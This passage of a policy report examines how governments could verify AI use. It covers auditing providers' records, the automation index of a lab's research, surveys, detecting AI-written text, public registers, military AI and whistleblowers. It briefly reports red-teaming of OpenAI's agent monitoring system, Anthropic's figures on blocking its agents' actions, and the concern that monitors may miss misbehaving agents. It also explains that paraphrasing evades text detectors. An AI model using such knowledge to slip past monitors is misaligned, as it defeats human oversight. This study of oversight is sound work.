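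Auditors can estimate a detection rate by comparing two searches for abusive accounts. Suppose one team finds 200 accounts with a classifier, and another finds 150 by following tips from the police and security firms. If 60 accounts are on both lists, the classifier caught 60 of the 150 accounts that the tips revealed, or 40 per cent. If it catches the same share of all abusive accounts, there are 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 of them, and the two teams together found 290. This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent. A skilled criminal who avoids the classifier is probably also less likely to attract a tip, so the true total would be higher than 500.

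Planted violations are a better test. Testers try to break the rules without warning the monitors, and count how often the monitors catch them. In October 2026, METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The two found several new vulnerabilities. The same approach would work for testing how providers monitor customers, though it only measures how often monitors catch the tricks that testers think of.

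Anthropic's figures for monitoring its own agents show how little can be learned from counts alone. In August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents, of which an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most bad behaviour.

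### A ceiling on automated research

Suppose governments agreed that AI could lead no more than 30 per cent of the research at any AI laboratory. In one respect, this rule would be easy to audit through providers' records, because the laboratory is both the provider and the deployer. It has the requests sent to the model and the plans, messages and code that show what those requests were for.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype of the measurement such a rule would need. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, for work done without AI, to AL5, for work AI does with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

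*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026, in Chinese) reports that Anthropic sampled its work records from July, including Slack messages, and compiled about 15,000 research tasks. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the AL ratings. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent by August, when more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

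Anthropic itself says that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that other developers could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it. Validation would take considerable work.

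An auditor would first have to confirm that the records covered all the company's research. Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time covers only its most-used internal platform, so an auditor would have to examine the others too. A company trying to stay under a limit could also move automated work to a subsidiary or contractor. Accounts of its computing power would help expose this, because a large amount of hidden research would leave many chips unaccounted for.

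The auditor would then need to draw a new sample and have human experts rate it without seeing Claude's ratings. A random sample of about 820 tasks would be enough to estimate a share of 26 per cent to within three percentage points, and with 15,000 tasks the sampling error would be less than one point. The boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" matters much more than sampling error. At least 64 per cent of Anthropic's research was at AL3, and if the rater should have put a tenth of that at AL4, the share that Claude leads would be more than 32 per cent, which is over the ceiling. A company could also lower its measured share by adding a brief human approval in the middle of a task that AI had led, so that the task looked like collaboration.

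The result also depends on how the index weights tasks. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 would each take a person two hours while the other 74 would each take eight. AI then leads 26 per cent of the tasks but only 8 per cent of the work by hours. Other measures from the same company vary at least as widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one such measure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive AI agents worked six hours in August for every hour an employee worked.

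| Measure at Anthropic, 2026 | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude leads | 26% | Mint |
| Research in which Claude at least collaborates | More than 90% | Mint |
| Code that Claude writes | About 80% | The Next Web |
| Hours worked by interactive agents, out of agents' and employees' hours combined | About 86% | Calculated from Wilmers and colleagues |

Only the first of these figures would fall within a ceiling of 30 per cent. Negotiators would therefore have to write the task list, the weights and the rating instructions into the agreement, much as START I specified how to attribute warheads to a missile. They would also have to update the list as research changed. Anthropic took its tasks from July's records, so the list may omit work that people did in February but no longer did by July, which would affect the comparison between the two months.

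Audits can also go out of date quickly. The share that Claude leads rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August. At that rate, a quarterly audit could be 12 points out of date by the next one.

Governments could instead limit the acceleration that automated research causes, which is closer to what worries them. METR tried to measure this acceleration at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language account of METR's report, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain. If an agreement prohibited laboratories from more than doubling their earlier pace, this measurement could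 not show whether Anthropic had complied.

The uncertainty already has practical consequences. Anthropic's safety policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought after reading the report that the company had probably crossed that threshold.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers a narrower approach. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest identifying the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm and setting thresholds for them. An auditor could more easily check a few well-defined activities than a share of everything a laboratory does. But the laboratory could relabel its work, and someone would have to know in advance which activities were dangerous.

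### Who could carry out the audit

METR's investigation is the closest thing so far to an outside audit of this kind. Anthropic gave METR's researchers data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview staff. This access changed the result because the acceleration in Anthropic's AI development came from internal models that the public could not use, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that, in METR's view, the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

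Access to working records also let METR discount weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight, because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had made a similar complaint about a staff survey in the company's February risk report, and its review of that report (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

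But outsiders could not check METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing such details could cause an audit meant to slow a race to speed it up. This is an example of the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement could reduce the problem by letting the company redact the evidence but not the auditor's finding on whether it had exceeded the limit.

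An auditor also has to be independent. METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation takes no payment for its risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models. It still depends on companies inviting it in, and no law prevents a company that dislikes a report from refusing to invite it again.

Embedded evaluators would be based inside the company. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that, under Anthropic's plan, people from several outside organisations would have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what employees have. Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds that they would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. They could follow a project from the first instruction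 to the finished experiment, as rating it on the automation scale requires. But a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, and evaluators who work in its office for months may become reluctant to embarrass their hosts.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The auditor could confirm that a company follows its own internal controls. To check a limit on automated research, the auditor would need a common definition of that research and the right to examine raw records, and a voluntary accord is a weak basis for demanding either.

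An auditor acting under state law has more authority but a narrower scope. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to give those third parties access to usage records. Auditors appointed under a state law can check compliance only with the duties in that law, and the duties in SB 53 do not cover the share of research done by AI.

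The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fist and colleagues support such legal duties but want companies to publish most information about automated research voluntarily, whereas ARI proposes compulsory quarterly disclosures. Voluntary publication would leave governments with little to act on if a company chose to publish less.

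Rival governments would also distrust each other's auditors. China would not accept an American nonprofit's audit of Anthropic as sufficient, nor would the United States accept one by a Chinese auditor in Beijing. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that countries without leading AI laboratories would make better verifiers, since they have no companies to favour and less use for stolen secrets. It proposes Australia, but acknowledges that China may not regard an American ally as neutral.

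### What the records leave out

Even an auditor with full access to a provider's records would see only part of AI use. Some business customers pay for a service that does not keep their conversations, and providers delete many other conversations after a fixed period. Billing systems still count the tokens, so the size of this gap is often known. If 15 per cent of use is missing and programming makes up 36 per cent of the rest, programming's true share is between about 31 and 46 per cent. That range might be precise enough for a statistic, but the records could not establish that a particular use never occurred, because it could be in the missing 15 per cent.

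Other firms resell access to models. A customer may reach Claude through a cloud company, or through an app whose maker sends thousands of people's requests from a single account. The January edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) covered only Claude's consumer service and transcripts from the interface that Anthropic sells directly to software developers. An auditor would need the resellers' records to cover the remaining use, and each reseller has its own customers and contracts.

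People also divide their use among providers. If one company has 60 million users in a country and another has 50 million, the two together may have between 60 million and 110 million, depending on how many people use both. Matching the names on the two lists would give the total but would create a more intrusive record than either company has now. A violator could also split a forbidden task among several services instead of several accounts. Running an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with any provider.

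Even a complete record often lacks context, as when a security consultant and a criminal paste in the same code. Coding agents leave fuller records, and a privacy-preserving study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people. But the volume of these records makes them hard to review. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so a supervisor's approval in the log may be very weak evidence that they read the work.

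### Privacy and surveillance

The main objection to usage audits is that they could turn AI companies into a surveillance system. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, legal trouble and political doubts, often in more detail than they would give a search engine. If they think an auditor may read the conversation, some will stop asking, including people who need help. A government that obtained the records could also use them to find its critics.

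Keeping records creates part of this risk even if nobody audits them. In May 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve users' deleted conversations as possible evidence, although the users had no part in the dispute.

Methods like Clio's address some of these concerns, because people see only summaries of large groups. Clio's developers acknowledge two remaining risks. Personal details could survive every stage if the stages fail in the same way, which is plausible when similar models write and check the summaries. A summary could also reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member, for instance that people in a small religious group often ask about leaving it.

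A determined attacker can make leaks more likely. For example, a rule that deletes groups of fewer than 50 conversations gives weak protection if the attacker can write the 49 other conversations in a group with the target's. *CLIOPATRA* concludes that private details can leak from the published summaries despite all the layers of protection.

Differential privacy would give a firmer privacy guarantee. The provider adds random noise to each published count, so that including or removing any one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If each person contributes one conversation and ε is 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 14. Noise of that size makes no practical difference to a count of 360,000 conversations about programming, but it hides a count of three conversations about making a pathogen. Because the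 method makes individuals undetectable, it suits claims about totals but cannot be used to catch a violator.

Misuse detection therefore needs legal and organisational safeguards instead. A law could fix the list of questions that auditors may ask, require a judge's approval before anyone reads a named person's conversations, and make auditors publish how many they read. Automatic checks in a neutral data centre would keep most conversations from human readers.

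These safeguards depend on the government that applies them. Classifiers built to find people planning epidemics could also find people planning protests, and users couldn't tell that the list of forbidden topics had changed. Publishing the list would help, but violators would learn what to avoid, and a government that controlled both the judges and the auditors could keep a second, secret list.

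## Surveys, statistical traces and declarations by organisations that use AI

Providers' records leave out models that people run on their own machines, and reading those records can expose private conversations. A government could avoid both problems by asking users what they do with AI, but it would then depend on users knowing the answer and being willing to give it.

### Surveys of firms and workers

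Three measures of the share of businesses using AI in the first half of 2026 range from about a fifth to about nine-tenths. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports the lowest share, 17 to 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) reports about half. Ramp, a payments company, counts how many of its American customers pay for AI. The highest share comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey.

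| Measure | What counts as using AI | Whose use it covers | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | A sample of all US employers outside farming | 17–20%, December to May |
| Ramp index | A payment for an AI product or service in the month | Ramp's business customers | 50.4%, March |
| McKinsey survey | Regular use in at least one business function | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Nearly 90%, May to June |

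Chance cannot explain gaps this wide. Allen (2026) reports in a Federal Reserve research note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, that about 20,000 firms answered each Census survey in late 2025. A simple random sample of that size would measure a share of 20 per cent to within about half a percentage point. Only about one firm in ten replied, which could bias the result, but the surveys also differ in their samples and questions, and those differences are easier to trace.

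Large firms use AI more than small ones, and most firms are small. In Allen's figures, 95 per cent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only 27 per cent of workers. The Census Bureau counts all firms equally, whatever their size. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents, by contrast, work for organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output, which does not correct for the number of respondents from large companies.

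*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Weighting by employment therefore raises the measured rate of use from 18 to 32 per cent. Allen cites a much higher figure, 78 per cent, from a November 2025 survey of executives that was also weighted by employment. Allen thinks differences in samples and units are probably the main reason for the gap between 18 and 78 per cent, but the working paper's figures suggest that weighting by employment accounts for only about a quarter of it. The rest must have other causes, such as the wording of the questions or pressure on executives to report that they use AI.

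A small change in a survey's wording can change the result a lot. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured share rose from about 10 to 17 per cent. The share rose because many firms had already been using AI for marketing or accounting, which the old question left out. The European Union's survey gives firms a list of eight technologies, and the St. Louis Fed's economists estimated from European patterns that about 34 per cent of American firms were already using AI for some purpose in early 2025. That is twice the share the revised American question found later in the year, so either the list helps more firms remember their use or the European pattern doesn't hold in the United States.

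The Census Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The new question, reproduced in Willison's (2026) *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, also has new examples, such as computer vision for quality control. In the first survey with this wording, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* records that the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent, then rose to 25.0 per cent in the next survey. Nobody has established whether the new name confused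 respondents. A treaty based on such a survey would have to fix the wording in advance, or a government could change its reported AI use by editing the questionnaire.

McKinsey has also changed how it defines AI use. In 2018 it counted companies that had embedded at least one AI capability in their processes or products, and 47 per cent qualified. In 2026 it counted companies that regularly used AI in one business function, and 89 per cent qualified. Some of that increase is real, but the survey cannot show how much.

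Payment records are less prone to errors of memory than reports of AI use. By September 2026, 55.9 per cent of the more than 85,000 businesses in Ramp's index paid for AI. However, Ramp's *How we built The Ramp AI Index* (2025) acknowledges that the company's customers may be keener on AI than other firms. Payment data also omit free tools and employees' personal accounts. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* notes that its similar method also misses AI features inside other software.

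Surveys and payment records could therefore each miss some of the AI use at the insurance company whose staff took up AI without a board decision. A manager who did not know that the claims handlers used chatbots might answer "no" to the Census Bureau. Ramp's data would include the company's payment for the programmer's coding agent, unless the programmer had used a personal card. It would not show the meeting summaries, because they came free with an update to the office software.

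The choice of sample can affect a survey's result even more than the choice of question. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of small firms whose owners had graduated from a Goldman Sachs training programme. In August 2026, 86 per cent of these firms used AI, compared with about 23 per cent of all firms in the Census survey for the same month.

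All these surveys sort firms into users and non-users, which hides large differences in how much they use AI. Among the firms that pay for AI in Ramp's data, the median firm spends $15.70 a month per employee, while the top 1 per cent spend a median of $9,568, about 600 times as much. Surveys of workers have a similar problem. Allen cites one in which 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12 per cent had used it every day in the previous week.

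A well-designed survey could support a claim about totals, such as whether AI use in a sector had doubled. Respondents have little reason to lie now, but they would have more if an agreement limited AI use and a "yes" could put their firm or country over the limit.

### Employees who hide their use

Some workers already have a reason to hide their AI use, because they fear a manager will forbid it or think less of their work. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Among employees who used AI at work, 57 per cent admitted to hiding it or presenting its output as their own, and nearly half to breaking their employer's rules on AI, for instance by uploading company information to a public chatbot.

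These people hid their use from employers but not from the researchers, so an anonymous survey of workers can detect use that a survey of firms would miss. Allen doubts that hidden use still accounts for much of the difference between the two kinds of survey, since executives now report very high rates of adoption. Hidden use remains a problem for declarations, because a firm can't declare use that its managers don't know about. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74 per cent of owners who used AI had no formal policy on their employees' use of it.

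People may also understate their AI use to researchers. For *Underreporting of AI Use* (2025), Ling, Kale and Imas asked university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60 per cent said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90 per cent of their peers did. The students may have exaggerated their peers' use, so the true share probably lies between the two figures.

Randomised response is an older survey technique for embarrassing questions. Each employee is asked whether they use AI against the rules and secretly tosses a coin. They answer "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell why a particular person said yes. If 65 per cent of the staff say yes, about 50 per cent of the staff did so because of the coin. The other 15 per cent are among the half who answered truthfully, so about 30 per cent of employees use AI against the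 rules. The technique protects respondents only because it cannot identify anyone, so it cannot be used to find a violator.

### Estimating AI use from text and code

Analysts can also look for signs of AI use in published text. AI models use certain words more often than people do, and some of these, such as "pivotal" and "intricate", became much more common in scientific papers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. From this increase, analysts can estimate how much of the text AI produced, without having to ask the writers.

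Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of sentences that people write and 5 per cent of those that AI writes. If α is the share of sentences written by AI, the word's overall frequency f is

f = 0.01(1 − α) + 0.05α

If the word appears in 1.8 per cent of all sentences, α is 20 per cent. A sample of 100,000 sentences would estimate α to within about two percentage points, provided the two starting frequencies were right.

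Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to many words at once in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. They measured word frequencies in papers from before ChatGPT and in text that a model had written from outlines of such papers, then found the mixture of the two that best matched newer papers. Their sample contained about 1.1 million papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. They estimated that by September 2024, AI had written or substantially altered up to 22 per cent of sentences in computer science, but no more than 9 per cent in mathematics and in the *Nature* group of journals.

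The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and AI sentences in known proportions, and the estimates came within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. An error of that size matters little for computer science, but it means the 9 per cent figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 13 per cent. The papers are also at least two years old, and the shares are probably higher now.

Such methods estimate the share of AI-written text in a large collection much better than they judge a single document. In 2023 OpenAI released a detector that recognised 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones, and withdrew it after six months because of its low accuracy. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, the detector would flag 52 of those and 72 of the human ones, so most of the flagged essays would be human-written. An analyst could still correct the total for these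 errors, as with the classifiers that sort chatbot conversations. The detector would flag 12.4 per cent of the essays, and (12.4 − 9) ÷ (26 − 9) is 20 per cent, the true share. With many more than 1,000 essays, the estimate would be fairly precise.

False accusations are also more common for some writers than for others. In another 2023 study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, probably because the writers used a narrower vocabulary. A rule that punished people on such evidence would do the most harm to those writing in a second language.

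Editing weakens detection further. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*, used a model to rewrite AI text, and the share that one detector caught fell from 70 to about 5 per cent. They proposed that providers keep their models' answers and search them for a match to a suspect text. This would work better, but it would bring back the privacy problem of providers' records and would not cover open-weight models run on private machines.

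People also change how they write. Researchers found that "delve", a word many readers associated with ChatGPT, became less common in scientific abstracts after early 2024, although AI use had probably not fallen. In the example above, suppose AI still writes 20 per cent of sentences, but editing cuts the word's frequency in AI text from 5 to 3 per cent. The word would then appear in 1.4 per cent of all sentences, and an analyst using the old frequencies would estimate AI's share at 10 per cent. If people instead picked up the word from AI and used it in 1.5 per cent of their own sentences, the estimate would be 30 per cent. Analysts therefore have to keep updating the frequencies for both AI and human text, but every year it gets harder to find new text that people certainly wrote without AI.

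Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions, the small blocks of code that make up software, by their style. For training examples, they had one AI model describe a human-written function and another write a new function from the description. They then applied the classifier to more than 30 million sets of changes by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new functions by American developers at the end of 2024.

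In tests, the classifier scored a randomly chosen AI-written function higher than a randomly chosen human-written one about 96 per cent of the time. That is good for a statistical estimate but would produce many false accusations. The study covered only public Python code, while banks and armed forces keep their code private. A classifier trained on code from 2024 models may also fail to recognise code from newer ones.

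Some coding agents now label their work with the tool's name. Developers can remove the label, so counting labels gives a minimum for AI use rather than a total.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Surveys and word counts can describe AI use in general, but a law usually has to apply to particular organisations. New York City began enforcing one of the first such laws, Local Law 144, in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and sex bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

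Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had published an audit. The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if its score is the sole basis for the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a person's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the test, and need not publish anything if it decides that the tool does not.

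A missing report could therefore mean that the employer used no AI, that it used a tool outside the law's scope, or that it was breaking the law. The researchers called this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported results above a common threshold, below which discrimination is suspected. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that their tools fell outside the law.

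Enforcement did little to settle the question. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. The department relied mostly on complaints and received only two in two years. Few complaints were to be expected, since an applicant rejected by software usually does not know that software was involved. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place.

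The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They had no better legal powers or technology, so much of the failure came from how the department had done its checks. But the auditors still could not observe the hiring process, which is why they called the cases possible violations. Compliance would be easier to verify if every large employer had to file a statement saying whether it used such a tool. A false statement could then be a violation in itself, as it would be under an arms treaty.

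### Registers of government AI

Several governments publish lists of the AI their own agencies use. One might expect these lists to be fairly complete, because a government has more power over its departments than over private employers.

Since February 2024, central government departments in the United Kingdom have had to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that strongly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. In November 2024, *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a tool since the requirement began. The register held 33 records by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. It has grown since, but without an independent list of tools, nobody can calculate what share of them it contains. An earlier survey by the National Audit Office found that 37 per cent of 87 public bodies were using AI. The survey and the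 register use different definitions, so comparing them suggests only that records were missing.

The rules exempt some sensitive information, including matters of national security, and set no fine for a department that publishes nothing. Parliament and the press can embarrass the department, but only after someone learns about the tool from another source.

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI every year since a 2020 executive order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the lists in 2023. Twenty of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of the 20 lists left out required information or contained errors. The 2024 lists contained more than 2,000 uses. At 11 agencies that the GAO studied more closely, the number rose from 571 to 1,110 in a year.

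Some of that increase came from better reporting rather than more AI. The entries also differ in size. A chatbot given to 50,000 employees and a program that sorts one agency's post may each be recorded as a single use. The register therefore can't show how much AI the government uses, but journalists and auditors can use it to find out which systems to ask about.

The American lists have a larger, deliberate gap. The Defense Department does not have to publish its individual uses, and intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt. Other governments would most want to know about these uses.

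### European duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to register high-risk AI systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. Companies that sell these systems will have to list them in an EU database, and public authorities will have to register their use of them. Private organisations that use them generally will not, so the database might show that a credit-scoring product exists without showing which banks use it.

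The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, assign trained people to oversee the system, and report serious incidents. The rules are most specific for systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must record who they were. An inspector could draw a random sample of matches and check that the log names two people for each.

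This would be a much better basis for checking a claim about practice than a general promise of human oversight. But the log cannot show that the two people looked at the photographs. The deployer also holds the only copy of many logs, so an inspector who arrives after seven months may find nothing. And a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, which gives the provider some of the same discretion that employers have in New York.

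Most of these duties do not apply yet, so nobody knows how well they work. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

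### What armed forces report

Most of these registers and laws therefore do not cover military AI use. States have instead made political promises about it. More than 50 have endorsed a declaration, launched by the United States in 2023, that calls for senior officials to oversee important military AI systems and for staff to be properly trained. It does not require a person to approve each attack. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

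These promises are not legally binding, and none provides for inspection. Support has also weakened. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a new set of principles for military AI, and the United States and China were not among them.

Outsiders have to rely mostly on what each state chooses to publish. A treaty obliges many countries to review the legality of new weapons, but they do not have to publish the reviews, and few do. A defence ministry can release its policy on human control without showing how officers apply it. Foreign governments can compare a declared number of missiles with satellite photographs, but they cannot check a policy this way.

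Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on military AI, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. Governments could, for instance, tell each other how they test systems or invite foreign officers to watch an exercise. These measures might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, even if no one could verify what governments said about their testing. But they would be poor evidence that an army followed its own rules in wartime, since the host would choose what to show.

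The most detailed public claims about human review in combat have come from insiders. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to check each target independently. Verifying a rule on human review would require settling this kind of dispute, but no inspector had access to the records that might have done so.

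### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

Insiders can report things that records do not contain, such as what a project was for, whether a reviewer had time to think, or whether managers told staff to leave something off a declaration. They can also reveal work that outsiders did not know to look for. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it.

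Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods that states could use soonest, because neither needs new technology. They propose narrow programmes in which staff report violations privately to the verifying body instead of publishing secrets. Private reporting would reduce the risk to the host, but the host would still have to trust the people who received the reports. They are unsure how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

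A simple model shows how much the number matters. If n people know about a violation and each has an independent chance p of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent, a secret shared by five people has about a 5 per cent chance of coming out in a year. With 50 people, the chance is about 39 per cent, and with 500 it is over 99 per cent.

However, p may be far lower than 1 per cent. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) estimated it from three real conspiracies that insiders had exposed, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, even 500 insiders would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of exposing a secret in a year. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the people in them had not been offered rewards or protection. People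 in one organisation also influence one another, so their decisions are not independent. The model supports with confidence only the conclusion that large violations are riskier for the violator than small ones.

Inspectors can interview staff without waiting for anyone to come forward. They can choose people at random, question them separately and compare their accounts with one another and with the records. The odds work as they do for random missile inspections. If 20 of a laboratory's 200 researchers know that it is exceeding a ceiling on automated research, inspectors who interview ten will probably choose at least one of them. If only two know, the chance is about 10 per cent. Detection then depends on that person telling the truth or lying badly. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

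Few people will speak freely in front of their employer. Before the 2003 war in Iraq, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. Most scientists still asked for an official or a tape recorder in the room, presumably because they feared the consequences of being interviewed alone.

Whistleblowers are easier to protect within a single country. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. But its main protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happened to discover a violation might not qualify. Contracts can also discourage people from speaking. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees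 to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company then released former employees from those terms.

A national law does little to protect someone who reports their own government to a foreign inspectorate, because the government may treat the report as treason. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear site in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. An international agreement would need a confidential way to reach inspectors and refuge abroad for people who used it and no longer felt safe. Every member would also have to promise not to prosecute those people, though a government that intended to cheat might break that promise too.

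Insiders would be most useful for checking rules that take many people to break. Hundreds of researchers might notice if a laboratory gave most of its work to AI, and many officers would know if their unit approved targets without reading the evidence. But a person who uses an open model at home to design a pathogen might have no colleagues to report it. There may also be fewer witnesses as organisations hand more work to AI agents, because a project that once needed 50 engineers might need only five people who know what it is for.
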